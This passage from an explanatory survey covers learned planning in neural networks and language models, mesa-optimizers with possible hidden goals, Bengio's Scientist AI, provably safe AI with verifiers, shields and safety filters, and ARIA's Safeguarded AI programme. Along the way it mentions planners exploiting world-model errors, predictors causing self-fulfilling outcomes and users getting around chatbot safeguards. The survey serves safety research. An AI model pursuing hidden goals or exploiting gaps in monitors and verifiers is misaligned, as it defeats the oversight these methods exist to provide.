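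In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how that network plans. They could read the plan from 59 of its channels, which are grids of numbers that match the board. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, and others make competing paths suppress each other. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

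The 2025 paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the path channels do not represent a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The evidence that the network learned to search is strong. It is less clear that it represents an objective, as the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires, because part of its preference comes from how the plan spreads.

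Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Two studies extend these findings to language models, which some planners use as predictors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones plan more. In many cases, internal features represent a word the model will use later and influence the words that lead up to it. But the models learn to plan separately for each common task rather than through one general mechanism. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that suitable training can produce a transformer with *k* layers that looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead in a search problem, which is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. Limiting a network's depth therefore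 does little to prevent it from learning to look far ahead.

### Has a planner's world model ever pursued its own goal?

There is no known case of a world model inside an explicit planner pursuing a goal of its own. The Sokoban networks are whole agents trained with reinforcement learning to earn reward, and Leela's network is a policy prior. The robot planners' failures have simpler explanations, such as the wrong positions in the Wall data.

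This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because few people have looked for it. The robot experiments measured prediction errors and success rates, which would not show whether the errors served a common purpose. Researchers could test this better by keeping one world model, giving the planner many unrelated objectives, and checking whether the model's errors repeatedly lead to the same kind of outcome. They would also have to rule out patterns in the training data as the cause.

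### What the theorem on general agents implies

The Sokoban networks learned parts of a world model without being asked to. By the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, sufficiently general agents have to learn one. The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as input, such as reaching one place and then another. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* parts, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability *P*, one can then extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

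$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot that has to cross a wet floor ten times could be made to choose at the start between slipping at most seven times and slipping more than seven times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with other limits reveals roughly how likely a slip is. If the true probability is 0.8 and the robot succeeds at least 80% as often as an optimal robot would, the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth for goals with up to 11 parts, and within 0.063 for goals with up to 101 parts.

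In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked well for agents that failed some goals completely, although the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover such agents. The proof requires that the agent can fully observe an environment with a finite number of states.

The theorem offers some hope of separating an agent's world model from its goals after training. If engineers can extract a world model from an opaque agent, they can use it to check the agent's plans. But they still won't know what the agent is trying to achieve, because the extracted model only describes how the world works.

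It also gives a reason to be cautious about powerful policy priors. If a planner's prior could reach many multi-step goals by itself, the planner would contain two world models, the separate one and one inside the prior. Engineers who corrected the separate model, as in Wall, would leave the prior's model unchanged. The prior's model could in principle support plans for goals the prior was never trained on.

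However, the theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. It also doesn't apply to a prior such as Leela's, which has only one goal, and the paper proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of each action needs no world model. Most importantly, the theorem shows that a general agent must contain a world model but doesn't show the converse, so it doesn't rule out an AI system that predicts well and has no goals.

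### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the main proposal for such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call each of these a matter of degree and aim for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

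*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for Scientist AI. A language model that reads a guard's report saying "the diamond is safe" learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI's data would instead record that the guard made this claim, with its date and source. Whether the diamond is safe would be a separate statement, and the system would estimate its probability as a possible explanation of the claim. Users could then ask the system what is true instead of what a person would say.

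The system could also reason in steps. A second network, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements, and the predictor would assign each a probability. People could read these statements, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the SmartVault problem, because the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

Their main protection against hidden goals is a rule that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The predictor must learn from a fixed set of data, and engineers may not choose between versions of it based on how well they performed in use. The goal-image planners that learned from fixed recordings come close to meeting this condition, but MuZero doesn't, because its search produces the games it learns from.

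Much of Scientist AI has been designed but not built. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero published the formal safety argument, which lists requirements for converting ordinary text into labelled claims but does not give a finished method. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still under construction.

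#### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world even if nobody gives it a goal. Suppose a bank's customers believe a published forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is 10%, most customers stay calm and the actual chance is 10%. If the forecast is 99%, they panic and the actual chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a much lower expected squared error, 0.0099 instead of 0.09. Training that scored forecasts by what happened after publication would therefore favour a predictor that causes bank runs.

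Scientist AI's training rules exclude that score. The predictor would estimate the effects of publishing each forecast, and separate code would choose among the forecasts by written criteria, such as safety. A later training run could include observations made after publication, but only as ordinary facts. The developers would also have to avoid reintroducing the score themselves, as they would if they kept whichever design had forecast best in deployment.

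#### A hidden goal that arises by accident

Training might still produce a mesa-optimizer that nothing in the training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer this with a bound:

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor}\;\le\;C\times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely by chance.

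Nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real network, but *C* may not be small, because one internal rule can produce many coordinated errors. If training favours compact rules, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, it may produce such a rule more easily than chance would. In a harmless example, Leela's general preference for safe moves changed its choice in a similar way in thousands of puzzles. Bengio and colleagues include accidental effects of this kind in *C* and argue, but do not demonstrate, that they are limited.

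#### Agency added from outside

A predictor becomes part of an agent when someone connects it to a program that proposes actions. Bengio and colleagues intend this use, and *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and other code would allow the patch only if the predicted risks stayed within set limits. The combined system is an explicit planner with a learned world model and a written safety rule much like LeCun's guardrails.

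The safety argument does not cover the complete agent, people who misuse an honest predictor, or harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The robot planners exploited mistakes of this last kind in Wall and Cube, where the world models had no detectable goals. Even a predictor that certainly had no goals would therefore need some protection against the search that uses it.

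## Proving plans safe against a world model

A planner can exploit errors in a world model even if the model has no goals, so some researchers want a system to act only after a separate program has proved that its plan is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

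The plan can come from any source, including an opaque network, because the verifier checks the plan rather than the system that produced it. Language-model systems with sound critics work similarly, but Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

They argue that testing alone cannot give this level of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might, for example, become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

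### A bound that holds in the model

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet floor, and its specification allows a fall in at most 0.2% of crossings. In the model, the robot skids with probability 0.05, and a skid ends in a fall with probability 0.02. The verifier can prove a bound by giving each state *s* a number β(*s*), with 1 for a fall and 0 for a safe arrival. No number may be negative, and every other state has to satisfy

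$$\beta(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\beta(s')$$

where *P*(*s′* | *s*) is the model's probability that the plan leads from *s* to *s′*. Here 0.02 works for the skid and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for the start. The condition means that the number never rises on average as the robot moves. Since it starts at 0.001 and reaches 1 in a fall, the probability of a fall is at most 0.1%, which meets the specification.

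Such a list of numbers is a certificate. It can be very hard to find for a large system, but checking it takes one comparison per state.

The bound holds in the real building only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for the case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A plan that is certain to be safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the plan already has a risk *p* in the model, the two risks add up:

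$$P(\text{harm in reality})\;\le\;p+1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The formula counts any model error as leading to the worst possible outcome. The table shows the results for the robot, whose crossings take up to two steps each.

| Crossings | Risk of a fall proved in the model | Added if ε is 0.01% | Added if ε is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 18.1% |

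For a single crossing, the proof establishes the 0.2% limit only if ε is at most about 0.05%, so it works when ε is 0.01% but not when ε is 0.1%.

ε has to come from observing the world, since no proof about the model can supply it. The robot needs about 6,000 crossings without a particular outcome to be 95% sure that the outcome's probability is below 0.05%. The approach therefore still relies on testing, though engineers can reuse a well-tested model for many plans. As with the safe horizon, the limit has to hold wherever the plan might lead, so a low average error isn't enough.

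### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers managed to build it. The last column applies their levels to the robot.

| Level | World model | For the robot on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | an end-to-end policy |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a network that predicts skids |
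| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | machine-written theories of why wheels slip, compared with published ones |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | experts have approved every cause and probability |
| 4 | models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | a proof that the model covers everything the physics of wheels and water allows |
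| 5 | none; the specification holds in every possible world | "never send the wheels a speed command above 1 metre per second" |

The models learned by the robot planners and MuZero are at level 1. A simulator that a language model writes as code could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. The approach behind Scientist AI would start at level 2.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer models that people can audit because trained networks are often confidently wrong in new situations. Regulators can also see and challenge an auditable model's assumptions. Another reason is that the specification has to refer to something in the model. An engineer can write "the robot has fallen" if the model contains a variable for falling. If the model instead has 192 unnamed numbers, somebody first has to find out which of them represent a fall, which can be hard, as the SmartVault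 example showed.

But auditable models may predict less accurately, especially when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They expect a single system to use strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings.

### Shields built from samples

The best-developed experiments use shields, programs that block an agent's unsafe actions while it learns and acts. A traditional shield needs the true probabilities of the environment. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues built shields for environments where these are unknown. They sampled the result of every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, then computed intervals that contain all the true probabilities at once with 95% confidence. The shield assumes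 the worst values within these intervals, as robust planning does.

The wet floor example shows why the number of samples matters. If the robot skids in 5 of 100 trial crossings, a standard 95% interval for the skid probability is 1.6%–11.3%. If 2% of skids end in a fall, the top of that interval gives a worst-case fall risk of 0.23%, so the shield blocks the crossing. With 50 skids in 1,000 crossings, the interval narrows to 3.7%–6.5%. The worst-case risk is then 0.13%, and the shield allows the crossing. A shield that used the plain estimate of 5% would allow the crossing both times, even if the low number of skids in the first 100 crossings was luck.

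Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. The interval shields met the required safety level whenever the researchers could build them. Shields based on plain estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, though in many cases their agents earned high rewards. Agents with interval shields earned less at first, but with more samples their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman with few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

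The measured safety rates are rough because each comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. An agent that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would complete all 45 without a violation about 10% of the time. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the measurements, provided its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the samples come from the real environment. In these experiments, a simulator supplied them, including the results of dangerous actions. Engineers who can't safely try those actions on a real robot would also need a simulator, and they would have to assume it was accurate.

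An agent can also gather the samples while it works. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield as the agent explores. In their example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield assumes the risk is 10% and allows the action, which produces the data but may break the limit.

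Other researchers work without a complete model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether a manoeuvre of several steps will end safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps did, and the agent performed its task equally well. But the long-term judgment is a learned estimate, which can fail in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's value head does.

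### Noticing that the model has failed

Counting samples for every state works only if the states can be listed, which is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera. Such robots can use a safety filter instead. A learned value function estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can, and a backup policy takes over when that is too close. Engineers train this function on the world model's predictions, so errors in those predictions lead to errors in its estimates.

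In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data in which a simulated car never entered one of the forbidden areas. When they used the model to simulate the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe spot elsewhere. Like MOReL, their filter treats strong disagreement within an ensemble as a failure in itself.

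Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where this warning fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's predictions were wrong, but its disagreement stayed low. The car hit an obstacle under each of three earlier filters, including the one from Seo and colleagues.

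Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the car then observes. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent state, and decides whether to intervene based on the worst safety value within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the backup policy steered away in time.

Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the car crashes. It also assumes that the new journey resembles the ones used for calibration, which is doubtful in a slippery zone missing from the training data. The filter can react only after a prediction has failed, and the car had time to turn because the first sign of trouble was higher speed rather than a collision.

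Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same kind of monitoring for any system with a safety proof. If observations contradict the model, a trusted backup should bring the system to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This keeps *n* small in the formula, but it helps only if somebody checks the model against new observations before each renewal.

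### Safeguarded AI, from gatekeepers to cybersecurity

David Dalrymple also founded the largest attempt to build these tools, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its original plan, from 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. One strand developed the tools, another was to train AI systems to use them, and a third applied them. In April 2025 the applications strand had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

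ARIA cancelled the training strand in late 2025, shortly before it was due to choose a team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The strand's £18 million went to the tools.

ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turning to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events disproved this. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

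By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The earlier physical applications continue to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described, which gives an idea of how much human work an auditable model takes. Controlling power grids or supply chains with such guarantees is still a goal.

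ARIA's move to cybersecurity favours the method because a program's code almost completely determines what the program does, so the model can be nearly exact. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

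### People, biology and the definition of harm

Critics object that nobody can verify a model of a human body or a society. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. Even with a perfect theory of physics, a verifier could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

Their main answer is a conservative model, which covers many possibilities without predicting which will happen. Suppose a robot needs half a second to stop, and its model allows a person to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot always keeps 1 metre away, plus its own stopping distance, we can prove without modelling human psychology that it will never hit anyone while moving. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on extending such models to many more domains.

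With a conservative model, the robot could hardly move in a crowded corridor. Conservative models also work poorly when the danger depends on how people respond. A model that allows every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer includes a reader who uses it to hurt somebody, so the verifier would have to reject almost every answer. To approve any, it needs assumptions about what readers are likely to do, and nobody can verify those assumptions.

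Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's model might be accurate but unreadable, and a system with an inaccurate model can do serious damage too. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions visible.

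A separate objection is that a proof excludes only the harms defined in the specification. A robot proven not to fall may still break a vase. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. A specification can use a neural network to recognise harm, but the proof then depends on the network identifying it correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer for narrow tasks. An engineer could specify that a DNA synthesizer must never produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and a verifier could check the machine against the list without a model of disease. If the rule must also cover new pathogens, the verifier needs a model of how molecules cause illness, and the first objection applies again. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This makes a specification safer to optimize than an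 open-ended reward, but it doesn't help if the specification omits a harm.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described the verifier as a serious obstacle, because proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work. This obstacle is shrinking because AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since the program that checks the proof can be as short as a few hundred lines. A valid proof also covers every case in the model, so it is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

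Easier verification doesn't make the model more accurate. Suppose an AI system found a better plan for the robot and proved that the robot would never fall in 100 crossings in the model. With a model error of 0.1% per step, the bound on the real risk of a fall would still be 18.1%. Easier verification may even make the planner more likely to exploit the model's errors, because it can submit far more plans.

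Ammann therefore expects the plan to depend mainly on trust in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. ARIA is funding tools to help them, such as ones that look for hidden assumptions and for cases where a specification gives the wrong answer. AI systems can also do much of this search, but a checker can't certify that they have found every omission. How far people can rely on them depends on how reliable and aligned they are, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.
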